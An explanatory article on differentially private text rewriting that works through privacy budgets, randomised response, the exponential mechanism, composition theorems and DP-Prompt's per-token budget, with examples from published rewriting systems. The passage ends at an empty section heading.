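# Differentially private text rewriting: how the privacy budget adds up when the same text is rewritten several times

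## What a private rewrite promises

Differentially private text rewriting replaces a confidential text with a randomised version and gives a number that limits how much that version can reveal about the original. The owner can then share the version, for instance to train a classifier or query a remote language model, and keep the original private. The number, called the privacy budget and written ε, comes from differential privacy (DP), a definition that Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006 for statistics about databases. A smaller ε means more privacy. Rewriting the same text twice usually gives two different versions, and someone who sees both can learn more about the original than from either one alone.

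*Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues, 2026) compares six rewriting systems. In one of the test sentences, a customer reviewer had "previously used and bought from Boilerjuice", so the company "had on record somewhere a USER name and EMAIL ADDRESS for me". One of the systems, DP-MLM, replaces each word in turn with a random choice from a language model's suggestions. One run produced "normally purchased and purchased from The" and "Us name and Email Catalogue". Another run, with a smaller privacy budget, produced "simply usage and ate from The" and "Us name and Email Address".

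A reader of the first version would guess that somebody bought something from a party that now holds a name and some email-related item. The second version makes it more likely that this item is an address, though "Address" could be a random draw. Together, the verbs in the two versions hint that the original had one verb about using and one about buying, which is correct. Neither version includes the company's name. Agreement between the versions can also mislead. For example, they both contain the word "both" where the writer had "somewhere". The second version therefore gives the reader more evidence about the original but not certainty, and the definition of DP provides a unit for measuring that evidence.

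### The guarantee

A mechanism M takes an input x and returns a random output z. It is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring inputs x and x′ and every output z,

$$\Pr[M(x)=z]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')=z].$$

Neighbouring inputs are the pairs that the guarantee makes hard to tell apart. Which pairs count as neighbours is chosen separately from ε, and for text that choice matters at least as much. The formula holds with the two inputs in either order, so the ratio of the probabilities lies between e^−ε and e^ε.

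That ratio has a direct meaning for an observer who hesitates between two candidate originals. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing z are the odds before, multiplied by the ratio, and therefore

$$\frac{\Pr[x\mid z]}{\Pr[x'\mid z]}\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{\Pr[x]}{\Pr[x']}.$$

The blog *Ted is writing things* describes the two sides of the bound as betting odds after and before the output is released. The bound for three values of ε is as follows.

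| ε | Odds can move by a factor of at most | A 50% suspicion rises at most to | A 1-in-1,000 suspicion rises at most to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 95.7% |

The output barely changes the observer's odds at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 10 it can turn an unlikely guess into a near certainty. The table gives worst cases, and a typical output may change the odds much less.

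The observer's side knowledge affects only the prior odds, so the same factor holds for a stranger and for the writer's sister. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) worked this out for databases by comparing what an observer concludes with and without one person's data, and proved that limiting the difference is essentially equivalent to ε-DP. General findings complicate the comparison for databases, because a study that links smoking to cancer changes what anyone believes about a given smoker, whether or not that smoker took part. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) identifies three methods researchers use to separate such general knowledge from what leaks about the individual. A mechanism that reads only a single text avoids this problem, and the inequality above applies to it unchanged.

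Reading ε as a limit on how much an adversary's odds can increase also gives a way to choose it. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) proposes that a data holder first decide how large an increase is tolerable, then convert that limit into a budget. In its example, the data holder accepts a doubling of the odds for an adversary who starts with no leaning either way, and up to a tenfold increase for one who starts out leaning toward the wrong answer. The paper deals with databases, but if the same method is applied to two possible originals of one text, a doubling corresponds to ε = ln 2, or about 0.69.

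Many mechanisms meet a slightly looser condition, (ε, δ)-DP. For every pair of neighbouring inputs and every set S of outputs,

$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S]+\delta.$$

Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, describes δ as a failure probability and suggests values of at most one in a million, with an ε of around 1. δ has to be that small because a mechanism that publishes the original text verbatim with probability δ, and otherwise prints a blank page, satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = 0. If δ is one in a million and the mechanism is applied to a million texts, it publishes one of them in full on average.

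The set of outputs S also matters, more for text than for most data. Li and colleagues write the condition for one output at a time, which is enough only when δ is zero. A mechanism that copies the original text and appends forty random digits would pass this output-by-output test while revealing everything, because each single output has a probability of at most 10^−40, far below any δ in use.

### Which texts are neighbours

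In the original setting of differential privacy, a trusted curator holds a database with one record per person, and two databases are neighbours if they differ in one record. Pathiraja and Reiter distinguish an "unbounded" version, where one database has an extra record, from a "bounded" one, where both have the same size and one record differs. In either version, the other records help hide any one person's record. Local DP has no curator, and each person randomises their own text before anyone else sees it. The mechanism's whole input is then one person's text, with no other records to help hide it.

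At the document level, researchers treat any two texts as neighbours. A request for a flight to Los Angeles and a complaint about a drug's side effects must therefore produce any given output with probabilities within a factor e^ε of each other. *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy* (Igamberdiev and Habernal, 2023) notes that even twenty-word texts with a vocabulary of a thousand words allow 10^60 possible documents, and the mechanism has to make each one hard to tell from every other.

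The privacy guarantee limits how reliably a rewrite can preserve meaning. Suppose the texts people might write fall into N groups by meaning, and a rewrite succeeds if it lands in the same group as its original. For any fixed original, the chances of landing in the various groups sum to at most 1. Switching to an original that belongs to a given group can multiply the chance of landing in that group by at most e^ε. Averaged over the groups, a rewrite therefore succeeds with probability at most e^ε/N. With a thousand groups and ε = 1, that is 0.27%. Succeeding half the time requires ε to be at least 6.2, and reproducing one exact text out of 10^60 half the time requires at least 137.

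This partly explains why published document-level systems use budgets far larger than is usual elsewhere in the field. Igamberdiev and Habernal tested DP-BART, which adds noise to a language model's internal representation of the whole text, at ε from 10 to 2,500. They cite 0.01 to 10 as the usual range in other applications and concede that their lowest workable values are still too high for real-world protection. At ε = 250 the permitted factor is e^250, a number with 109 digits, so the formal guarantee contributes very little to whatever protection such a system gives in practice.

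Other systems give a weaker, token-level guarantee, under which two texts are neighbours only if they differ in one token (a word or piece of a word). At ε = 1, the output can shift an observer's odds on one token by a factor of at most 2.72, even if they know every other token in the sentence. The bound is multiplied by 2.72 for each further token that differs, a rule called group privacy. For two twenty-token sentences that differ in every token, it is therefore e^20, or about 485 million, whereas a document-level guarantee at ε = 1 would keep it at 2.72. Group privacy applies to a single output, while composition adds up the budgets of several outputs made from the same input.

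The Boilerjuice sentence shows how much a per-token ε can differ from the same ε for a whole text. At ε = 250 per token, DP-Prompt, which has a language model paraphrase the text, returned the sentence word for word, including the company name. At ε = 250 for the whole text, DP-BART returned "Martby Smm Srm NESS Sle".

Budgets quoted in the literature therefore need a unit. *With Privacy, Size Matters* (2025) runs one system at an ε of 0.5 to 3 per word and DP-Prompt at about 1.1 to 1.6 per token, while *Just Rewrite It Again* (2024) runs DP-Prompt at 137 and 206. The per-word system also uses a relaxed definition, metric local DP, in which the permitted factor grows with the distance between two words, so its ε differs in meaning from a standard ε even at the word level. *DP-Rewrite* (2022) points out that adding noise to individual words does not protect a text against privacy attacks the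 way rewriting the whole text can. Word-by-word replacement leaves syntax largely in place, and syntax can identify an author.

### Two basic mechanisms

The simplest mechanism protects a single yes/no fact, such as whether the reviewer has ever bought from Boilerjuice. Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965, under the name randomised response, for survey questions that people are reluctant to answer honestly. The respondent reports the truth with probability

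$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and the opposite otherwise. A "yes" is then exactly e^ε times as likely from a customer as from a non-customer, so the mechanism uses the whole allowance and no more. The truth comes out 52.5% of the time at ε = 0.1, 73.1% at ε = 1 and 99.995% at ε = 10. These match the middle column of the table above, since an observer who starts at even odds ends up exactly as confident as the report is reliable. A version with coins is common in textbooks: flip one, answer truthfully on tails, and on heads let a second flip decide the answer. That gives the truth three times in four, which is ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

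Text needs a choice among many options, and for that there is the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar devised in 2007. It requires a list of candidates and a score u(x, r) for how well candidate r suits the input x. The sensitivity Δ is the largest amount by which any candidate's score can change between two neighbouring inputs. The mechanism picks r with probability

$$\Pr[M(x)=r]=\frac{\exp\!\big(\varepsilon\,u(x,r)/2\Delta\big)}{\sum_{r'}\exp\!\big(\varepsilon\,u(x,r')/2\Delta\big)}.$$

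Moving to a neighbouring input changes the score by at most Δ, so the numerator changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The sum in the denominator changes by at most the same factor, so the ratio changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

Low-budget rewrites read as they do because the exponential mechanism picks words almost at random when ε is small. Suppose it chooses from a thousand words with scores between 0 and 1, so that Δ is 1, and one word scores 1 while the other 999 score 0. At ε = 1 the mechanism picks the right word 0.16% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random choice. At ε = 10 it does so 13% of the time, and at ε = 20, 96%. Four of the six systems that Li and colleagues compared use this mechanism. Three use it to choose tokens, since sampling a language model's next token from bounded scores is an instance of the mechanism, and the fourth uses it to choose whole subject-verb-object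 triples.

The other two systems, DP-BART and the older ADePT, turn the text into a vector, add noise in proportion to the vector's sensitivity, and decode the result. The privacy guarantee depends on getting the sensitivity right. ADePT's designers set it at 2C, where C is the limit they placed on the vector's length. Ivan Habernal showed in 2021 that the right value for the type of noise in question is 2C√n, for a vector of n numbers. The version that Igamberdiev and Habernal rebuilt has 1,024 numbers, so the original formula would add only 1/32 of the noise needed. Reading the rewrites would not reveal the error, because they look scrambled either way.

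### What a rewrite's owner may do with it

Further computation on a private output does not weaken its privacy guarantee, provided the computation does not use the original again. This property is called post-processing. It holds because, for any function f and any set S of final results, f(M(x)) is in S exactly when M(x) is in the set of outputs that f sends to S, and the DP inequality already covers that set. Anyone may correct a rewrite's spelling, translate it, or ask a language model to guess the original from it without increasing ε. Post-processing does not cover producing a fresh rewrite from the original or picking whichever of two rewrites is closer to the original, because both use the original again.

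### What counts as a good rewrite

Researchers judge the text itself in three main ways, two of which measure similarity to the original. The first counts shared word sequences, as the BLEU score from machine translation does. The second compares the vectors that a language model assigns to the two texts, which can register a paraphrase. *Just Rewrite It Again* treats this second kind of similarity as a goal in itself. Similarity conflicts with privacy, though, and the DP-Prompt rewrite that reproduced the Boilerjuice sentence has perfect similarity. The third measure is fluency, which is whether the rewrite reads like ordinary language, even if it has nothing to do with its source. Researchers usually measure fluency by perplexity, which is based on how improbable each successive word is, on average, under a language model.

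The most important measure is performance on a later task. Igamberdiev and Habernal rewrite a training set, train a classifier on the rewrites, and test it on unrewritten text. They report F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of a classifier's positive calls that are right with the share of true cases it finds. In their example of a good outcome, "I would like to fly from Denver to Los Angeles this Thursday" becomes "Show me flights to cities in California this week". The two share hardly any words, but a classifier learning to recognise flight enquiries can use either. On Snips, a set of short requests to a voice assistant, training on either the originals or DP-BART rewrites made without noise gives an F1 of 0.98. At ε = 500 the best DP-BART variant reaches 0.65. On two million Amazon reviews the same variant falls from 0.82 at ε = 250 to 0.33 at ε = 100, so cutting a document-level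 budget by more than half can remove most of the rewrites' usefulness.

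## The basic composition theorem: k rewrites cost the sum of their budgets

The owner of a text may rewrite it again because the first result was garbled, or because they want a separate version for each use. Under the basic composition theorem, the privacy budgets of all runs that read the original add up, so two rewrites at ε = 1 can together reveal as much as one at ε = 2. The theorem relies only on each run's own privacy guarantee, so it holds whether the runs use the same rewriting system or different ones.

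### The theorem and its proof

Suppose mechanisms M₁, …, M_k all read the same input x, each draws its own randomness, and each M_j is ε_j-differentially private under the same definition of neighbouring inputs. Then publishing all k outputs is ε-differentially private with

$$\varepsilon=\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\dots+\varepsilon_k.$$

For the proof, fix two neighbouring inputs x and x′ and any outputs z₁, …, z_k. The runs are independent, so the probability of getting all k outputs is the product of the separate probabilities, and the ratio between the two inputs is a product of separate ratios:

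$$\frac{\Pr[M_1(x)=z_1,\dots,M_k(x)=z_k]}{\Pr[M_1(x')=z_1,\dots,M_k(x')=z_k]}=\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\Pr[M_j(x)=z_j]}{\Pr[M_j(x')=z_j]}\le\prod_{j=1}^{k}e^{\varepsilon_j}=e^{\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_k}.$$

If an observer is trying to decide which of two texts was the original, each rewrite multiplies the odds by at most e^ε, where ε is that rewrite's budget. These factors multiply, so the budgets add. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) states the version for mechanisms with a δ. The δs also add, so k rewrites at (ε, δ) together satisfy (kε, kδ)-differential privacy.

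In practice the owner rarely chooses the second run independently of the first, but reads the first rewrite, sees that it lost the original point, and changes the prompt or switches to another system. The second mechanism then has two inputs, the original x and the first output z₁. The theorem still holds if, for every possible z₁, the second mechanism is ε₂-differentially private in x. The joint probability is now Pr[M₁(x) = z₁] times Pr[M₂(x, z₁) = z₂]. Replacing x by x′ changes the first probability by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and the second by a factor of at most e^ε₂, so the total budget is again ε₁ + ε₂.

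*Privacy Integrated Queries* (McSherry, 2010) describes a database system built on this rule. The data provider gives each analyst a total privacy budget. The system subtracts the budget each query uses and rejects any query that would exceed what remains. Analysts can base each query on earlier answers. The owner of a text could track rewrites in the same way, and could choose each new budget after reading the earlier rewrites, provided the running total can never exceed a limit set at the start.

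The condition "for every possible z₁" is essential. Steinke and Ullman (2020), in *Why Privacy Needs Composition*, show that composition can fail when a mechanism is safe only on average. Their example uses a long list of random yes/no bits, one per person. One algorithm publishes a noisy copy of the list, in which each bit is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The other takes a user's guess at the list and returns the entire list if the guess matches noticeably better than chance, and nothing otherwise. A user who knows nothing about the list will almost never guess that well, so this algorithm looks harmless when averaged over random lists. But a user who submits the noisy copy as the guess gets the whole list almost every time. Differential privacy excludes the guessing algorithm because the privacy bound has to hold for every input, including unlikely ones.

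### What counts is reading the original

The proof does not depend on whether the outputs resemble one another. Igamberdiev and Habernal give five DP-BART rewrites of one review, "It slows the game performance a bit, but it's totally worth it!" At ε = 2,500 the output is a fair paraphrase. At ε = 750 it is "It's that time of year again when we talk about kitty racing", and at ε = 250 it contains little except the word "morning". The other two rewrites used budgets of 500 and 1,000. Few readers would guess that all five have the same source, but the owner's guarantee against someone who holds all of them is only ε = 5,000, the sum of the five budgets, and half of that comes from the one good paraphrase.

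Identical outputs can also mislead. Suppose a randomised-response report on whether the reviewer has bought from Boilerjuice, made at ε = 1, reads "yes". An observer who started at even odds now has odds of 2.72 to 1 that the true answer is yes. The observer then receives a second page that also reads "yes". If it is a photocopy, the odds stay the same, because copying is post-processing and adds no evidence. If the owner ran the mechanism a second time, the odds rise to e², or 7.39 to 1. The pages look the same in both cases, so the observer can distinguish them only from the owner's record of how many times the mechanism ran on the original.

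### Nine answers to one question

In Steinke and Ullman's example of the simplest way to exploit repeated runs, an employer keeps asking a health insurer how many employees have a certain condition. The insurer adds fresh random noise to each answer, but the employer averages the answers until the noise cancels out.

For a single yes/no fact, averaging the answers means taking a majority vote. Suppose the owner answers the Boilerjuice question nine times by randomised response, with ε = 1 each time. Each answer is true with probability 73.1%, and the observer believes the majority. The table lists each possible count, its probability, and how far it shifts the belief of an observer who started at even odds.

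| True answers – false answers | How often | Odds for the truth | Confidence in the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 6.0% | 8,103 to 1 | 99.99% |
| 8–1 | 19.7% | 1,097 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 7–2 | 29.1% | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 6–3 | 24.9% | 20 to 1 | 95.3% |
| 5–4 | 13.8% | 2.7 to 1 | 73.1% |
| False answers in the majority | 6.5% | below 1 to 1 | below 50% |

The majority vote is correct 93.5% of the time. No other way of combining the nine answers is more accurate, because each "yes" multiplies the odds that the true answer is "yes" by e and each "no" divides them by e, so only the difference between the number of yeses and noes matters.

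The theorem puts the total at ε = 9, so an observer who starts at even odds can become at most e⁹/(1 + e⁹), or 99.99%, sure. A unanimous vote gives that much certainty, and it happens 6% of the time. The vote's average success is lower because most counts include a few false answers that cancel true ones. Kairouz and colleagues express the same limit in terms of the observer's two possible errors, which here are taking a non-customer for a customer and the reverse. If the two errors are equally likely, each can be as rare as 0.012% at ε = 9. With the majority vote, each occurs 6.5% of the time.

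The counterpart for a whole text is to count how often words recur across its rewrites. *DP-GTR* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses such a count defensively. It produces several private paraphrases of a prompt on the user's own machine and looks for words that recur despite the randomness. The designers expect these words to be either central to the meaning or hard to disguise, like names and places. A language model then writes a final prompt that avoids them, using the most fluent paraphrase as an example, and only that prompt leaves the machine. An observer who obtained all the paraphrases could use the same count to find the words worth attention. By the theorem, m paraphrases of n tokens each, at ε per token, have a total budget of mnε. The final prompt has the same budget, because avoiding words afterwards is post-processing and does not lower the total.

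If an attacker repeats a request exactly, the owner can defeat the attack by returning a stored answer. Steinke and Ullman point out that the attacker can still ask many different questions whose answers overlap. For example, a summary, a translation and a paraphrase of one letter answer different requests, but all three are made from the letter and reveal much of the same information.

### When the sum is exact and when it overstates

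For randomised response, the total cannot be below 9, because the unanimous vote has a probability ratio of exactly e⁹. Kairouz and colleagues state more generally that the sum cannot be tightened without allowing some extra δ, and that some mechanisms reach it. Smith's *Advanced Composition* (2025) likewise calls kε the best bound one can hope to prove for k runs that are ε-differentially private with δ = 0.

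Randomised response is also the worst case. Steinke shows that, for any two inputs x and x′, one can imitate any ε-differentially private mechanism by running randomised response on the question "x or x′?" and post-processing the answer. The mechanism's output therefore reveals no more about which text was the original than the randomised answer does. The imitation on x draws from one distribution of outputs, A, with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and otherwise from another, B. On x′, the two probabilities are swapped. Over nine runs at ε = 1, no method can identify which of two equally likely texts was the original more than 93.5% of the time.

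Many mechanisms reveal much less than the theorem allows. In the earlier choice among a thousand words by the exponential mechanism at ε = 1, the right word scores 1 and the other 999 score 0. Suppose that a different word is the right one for a neighbouring text, and that the owner draws nine times. A draw helps identify the original text only if it lands on one of those two words, which happens with probability 0.26%. About 97.6% of the time, none of the nine draws does, and the observer's odds do not change. Even a draw that lands on the right word multiplies the odds by only e^½, or 1.65, because the formula's denominator is the same for both texts. Nine such draws could multiply the odds by at most 90, whereas the theorem allows a factor of 8,103.

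Other pairs of texts come much closer to the bound. If moving to the neighbouring text lowers one word's score from 1 to 0 and raises all the others from 0 to 1, nine draws of that word multiply the odds by about 8,000. The theorem's bound must hold for such pairs, even in the rare case where all nine draws land on that word.

Steinke calculates how rare the worst outcome is for Laplace noise, a random error added to numerical answers. With k separate answers, the ratio reaches its maximum only if all k errors fall on the same side, which has probability 2^−k, or 1 in 512 for nine answers. Allowing a small δ to cover such outcomes gives a smaller total when there are many small budgets.

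Steinke notes that the owner can also add less noise than the sum of the budgets would imply when answering a set of different questions, if no pair of neighbouring inputs can change all the answers at once. This exception doesn't cover repeated runs of one rewriting system on one text. The pair of originals that is easiest to tell apart from one run's output is also the easiest to tell apart from every other run's, so each run adds evidence for distinguishing the same pair.

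### Separate data and separate words

McSherry shows that when mechanisms run on disjoint sets of records, their total budget is only the largest single budget, rather than the sum that applies when they run on the same records. The first rule is called parallel composition and the second sequential composition. Parallel composition holds because each person's record is in only one of the sets, so when that record changes, all but one of the ratios in the proof equal 1.

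Whether parallel composition helps with text depends on the definition of neighbours. Consider a system that replaces each word independently, with a budget of ε per word and using only that word as input. Under token-level neighbours, the ratio for the changed word can reach e^ε and the rest equal 1, so parallel composition applies and the whole rewrite is ε-differentially private. Under document-level neighbours, every word may differ. In *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022) multiply the n ratios and get a total budget of nε for a text of n words. *Spend Your Budget Wisely* (Meisenbacher, Lee and Matthes, 2025) gives the example of a ten-word document, which has a total budget of 10ε at ε per word.

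Repeated rewriting multiplies both figures by the number of runs, since each run uses the same words again. The totals below are for a twenty-word text at ε = 1 per word.

| Neighbouring inputs | One rewrite | Nine rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that differ in one word | 1 | 9 |
| Any two texts of twenty words | 20 | 180 |

The lower row covers only texts of equal length. Word-by-word replacement keeps the number of words, so a twenty-word output cannot come from a nineteen-word original, and no finite ε covers two originals of different lengths. Mattern and colleagues observe that such systems therefore restrict their guarantee to texts of one fixed length. They also warn that metric privacy, the distance-based relaxation, can hide the growth in the lower row. A longer sentence usually lies further from its alternatives, so the permitted factor grows with length while the reported ε stays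 the same.

Parallel composition also requires that each output word depend on only one input word. A language model that reads the whole sentence before it picks each word does not meet this condition. Changing "Boilerjuice" to another name can shift the probability of every output word, so the privacy losses add up across the output even for token-level neighbours. Parallel composition can fail too when a text is split by content. Suppose one run handles the names, another handles everything else, and each is ε-differentially private when a word is added to or removed from its share. Replacing a name with an ordinary word changes both shares, so the bound is 2ε.

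Recent work on word-level rewriting therefore reports the total budget for each document. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) gives every document the same total budget and uses the basic theorem to add up the ε values of its words, a step it finds missing in earlier comparisons. *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (2026) does the same with larger chunks of text. If ε per word were constant instead, a 200-word letter would have ten times the total budget of a 20-word note.

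### Anonymisation that does not compose

Older anonymisation methods have no equivalent of this theorem. One such method, k-anonymity, makes details such as age and postcode less precise until at least k people in the table share the same description, but leaves the sensitive column exact. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) examines what happens when two organisations publish such tables about overlapping groups of people.

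In their introductory example, two hospitals in one city each publish discharge records. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, where she lives, and that she visited both hospitals. Four records in one table match her description, and six in the other. AIDS is the only diagnosis that appears in both sets, so the employer learns that she has it, even though each table meets its own standard of anonymity.

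The experiment used two census databases, Adult with 30,162 people and IPUMS with 70,187. From each, the researchers drew two random subsets with 5,000 people in common, anonymised the subsets independently, and treated occupation as the secret. The simulated attacker looked up each shared person's group in both releases and kept the occupations that appeared in both groups. With groups of at least five, this left exactly one occupation for about 12% of the shared people in Adult and about 60% in IPUMS. Four or fewer occupations remained for more than 60% in Adult and around 95% in IPUMS.

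These figures assume that the attacker can always find the right group. For one of the anonymisation methods, a simple search rule found it about 70% of the time. Larger groups reduced the exposure, and with large groups a third or fourth release added little exposure. But larger groups also make the data less precise, and the groups in IPUMS already averaged close to 40 people when the required minimum was five. Two stricter variants of k-anonymity, which require variety among the sensitive values in each group, still allowed considerable breaches. Ganta and colleagues stress that the designers of these methods had not intended them for independent releases.

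The attack works because some facts in the tables are exact. If a group's list of occupations does not include "teacher", then nobody in that group is a teacher. An exact statement has probability zero under some of the alternatives, so its probability ratio is unbounded, and so is a product of such ratios. Redacted documents have the same weakness. If one clerk blacks out the names in a letter and another blacks out the places, anyone with both copies can recover the names and the places.

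If the two hospitals had each published ε-differentially private statistics, the two releases together could have changed the employer's odds about Alice by a factor of at most e^(2ε), even if neither hospital knew of the other. Ganta and colleagues prove that the looser (ε, δ) guarantees also hold when an attacker has arbitrary outside information. These guarantees limit only what the private releases add to the employer's knowledge, so if one hospital published exact tables, the employer could still learn whatever those tables reveal.

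### Recipients who pool their copies

Budgets also add up when an owner sends rewrites to several people, as in the hospitals example. Suppose a writer makes a fresh rewrite of one letter for each of four recipients, each at a document-level ε of 2. One copy can shift a recipient's odds between two candidate originals by a factor of at most e², or 7.4, which would raise a 50% suspicion to 88%. If all four compare their copies, the limit is e⁸, or 2,981, which would raise it to 99.97%. The owner should therefore add up the budgets of all fresh copies, whoever receives them. To keep the total at 2 with equal shares, each copy would have to use ε = 0.5.

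Copies can be pooled without collusion, because one company may run two of the receiving services, or breaches at two recipients may put both copies on the same forum. McSherry's system gives each analyst a separate allotment, so two analysts who share their results can together learn up to the sum of their allotments. Unless the owner can rule out pooling, the per-recipient figure describes only the protection against a recipient acting alone.

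The theorem also covers rewrites of different texts. Kairouz and colleagues define composition through a game in which an attacker tries to discover one hidden bit, such as whether a certain person is in the data. At each step the attacker chooses a new pair of databases and a private mechanism, and sees the mechanism's output on whichever database matches the hidden bit. The budgets add up even though the databases can change from step to step. Similarly, if a patient writes to a doctor and to an insurer about the same illness, and each letter is rewritten once at ε = 1 under a document-level guarantee, someone who obtains both rewrites may shift their odds that the patient has the illness by a factor of up to e².

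## How one rewrite spends its budget token by token

When a language model rewrites a text, composition applies even within a single rewrite. The model generates one token at a time, using the original text to choose each one. A 100-token paraphrase is therefore 100 random outputs computed from the same text, and their privacy budgets add up just as those of separate rewrites do.

### Sampling from clipped scores

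Utpala, Hooker and Chen (2023), in *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting*, turned this into a rewriting system, DP-Prompt. The owner puts the private text into a prompt that asks a pretrained language model for a paraphrase. The system then repeats four steps for each output token:

1. The model reads the prompt and the tokens written so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit.
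2. The system clips the logits to a fixed range from b_min to b_max, so that any score outside the range moves to the nearer end.
3. It divides the clipped logits u by a number T, the temperature, and converts them into probabilities.
4. It draws one token at random with those probabilities and adds it to the output.

The third step uses the formula

$$\Pr[v]=\frac{\exp(u_v/T)}{\sum_{w}\exp(u_w/T)},$$

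where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This is the exponential mechanism with the logit as the score. A high temperature flattens the probabilities and a low one concentrates them on the best-scoring tokens.

To get the privacy cost, write R for (b_max − b_min)/T and V for the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The numerator lies between exp(b_min/T) and exp(b_max/T), and the denominator is a sum of V terms between the same two limits. Hence, for every token and every original text,

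$$\frac{e^{-R}}{V}\;\le\;\Pr[v]\;\le\;\frac{e^{R}}{V}.$$

Two originals can therefore give the same token probabilities that differ by a factor of at most e^(2R), which makes the per-token budget 2(b_max − b_min)/T. The distribution of each token depends on the tokens before it, so the total comes from the version of the composition theorem in which later mechanisms may use earlier outputs. For n tokens it is

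$$\varepsilon=\frac{2n\,(b_{\max}-b_{\min})}{T}.$$

The appendix of Utpala and colleagues' paper restates this theorem without the 2, but the proof below it ends with the 2 included. *DP-MLM* (2024) gives the same per-token budget, 2(b_max − b_min)/T, for a model that replaces the words of a sentence one by one. *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) gives 4(b_max − b_min)/T, which is a valid bound but twice as high, so two papers can report different budgets for the same temperature.

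Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents*, prove a similar bound for a company assistant that answers questions from an internal database. Their neighbours are databases that differ in one record, and they replace the clipping range with Δ, the most any logit can change between neighbours. One record among thousands may barely change the logits, so Δ could be far smaller than the range. But they assume a value for Δ, and finding one for a large network is hard. Clipping limits how much the logits can differ for any model and any two texts.

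The table shows what the formula gives for logits clipped to between −95 and 8, a range of 103.

| Temperature | Highest-scoring token favoured over lowest by a factor of | ε per token | ε for 20 tokens | ε for 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10^44 | 206 | 4,120 | 30,900 |
| 1.5 | 7 × 10^29 | 137 | 2,747 | 20,600 |
| 154.5 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 27 | 200 |
| 2,060 | 1.05 | 0.1 | 2 | 15 |

*With Privacy, Size Matters* used this range with the open model FLAN-T5-Large, but rescaled the clipped logits to between 0 and 1 before sampling at temperatures from 1.25 to 1.75. Rescaling divides the logits by 103, so a temperature of 1.5 after rescaling has the same effect as 154.5 without it, and the third row applies. Without rescaling, the same range at temperatures of 1.5 and 1 gives the budgets of 137 and 206 that *Just Rewrite It Again* reports. Calculating the budget therefore requires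 both the temperature and the range of the logits it is applied to.

The third row also leaves the model almost no influence over the text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the model's first choice is drawn at most about once in 16,000 times. In a test example from Li and colleagues, a reviewer writes "I've only used it once and it helped!" and asks the company not to share their name or email address. At ε = 1,000 per token, DP-Prompt returned both sentences with only the capital letters changed. At ε = 10 per token, it returned "Imagesated was 70 contacts too People distinguish maximize" and similar gibberish.

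The formula overstates large per-token budgets because a probability cannot exceed 1. Once R is larger than ln V, the upper limit e^R/V passes 1, so the ratio between a token's probabilities under two input texts is at most V·e^R and the per-token budget is at most R + ln V. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and T = 1.5, that is 79 instead of 137. The total for 150 tokens falls from 20,600 to about 11,900, which is still far too large for a meaningful privacy guarantee. The correction makes no difference for budgets below about 20 per token, where the advanced composition theorem can give smaller totals in exchange for a small δ.

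### What the bound takes for granted

Utpala and colleagues ran their main experiments without clipping the logits, partly because ChatGPT, one of their models, did not expose them. They argue that the guarantee still holds because a computer can only store numbers up to some size. That is true, but the resulting ε is enormous. They ran the open models in a 16-bit number format whose largest value is 65,504. If the format were the only limit, the logits' range would be 131,008, and generating one token at T = 1.5 would use an ε of almost 175,000.

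Clipping reduces quality fairly little. Utpala and colleagues took the clipping limits from the smallest and largest logits on separate reviews, so the limits did not depend on the private text. They compared runs with and without clipping on film and business reviews, measuring how well a classifier recovered a review's sentiment and how well an attacker identified its author. The largest difference came from a seven-billion-parameter model at T = 0.75, where clipping lowered the sentiment F1 from 0.71 to 0.65 and the attacker's F1 from 0.53 to 0.45.

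Top-k sampling, a common setting in text generation, removes the guarantee. It draws only from the k highest-scoring tokens, so a token can have zero probability under one original and a positive probability under another, and no finite ε bounds that ratio. At T = 1.75, restricting the same model to its top 40 tokens raised the sentiment F1 from 0.36 to 0.64 and the F1 of an attacker trained on original reviews from 0.05 to 0.27.

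The theorem also assumes that nobody trained the model on the private documents, because training without added noise has no finite ε. *DP-Rewrite* demonstrates this with ADePT, the older system that adds noise to a vector. The researchers trained one copy on flight enquiries and another on requests to a voice assistant, then had each copy rewrite both sets. At ε = 1,000, the copy trained on the assistant requests rewrote them so well that a classifier trained on the result reached an F1 of 0.94. With rewrites of the same requests by the copy trained on flight enquiries, the classifier reached only 0.20. Those rewrites bore no resemblance to the requests but closely resembled the flight enquiries the copy had memorised.

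Utpala and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT and the open models may have been trained on their public test reviews. They argue that no paraphrases of those reviews were available to learn from, and that their attacks would have exposed verbatim copying. This supports their measurements, but the theorem's assumption may still not hold. They also note that sending a text to ChatGPT to be rewritten defeats the purpose of local DP, since the provider then sees the original.

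### Counting the tokens

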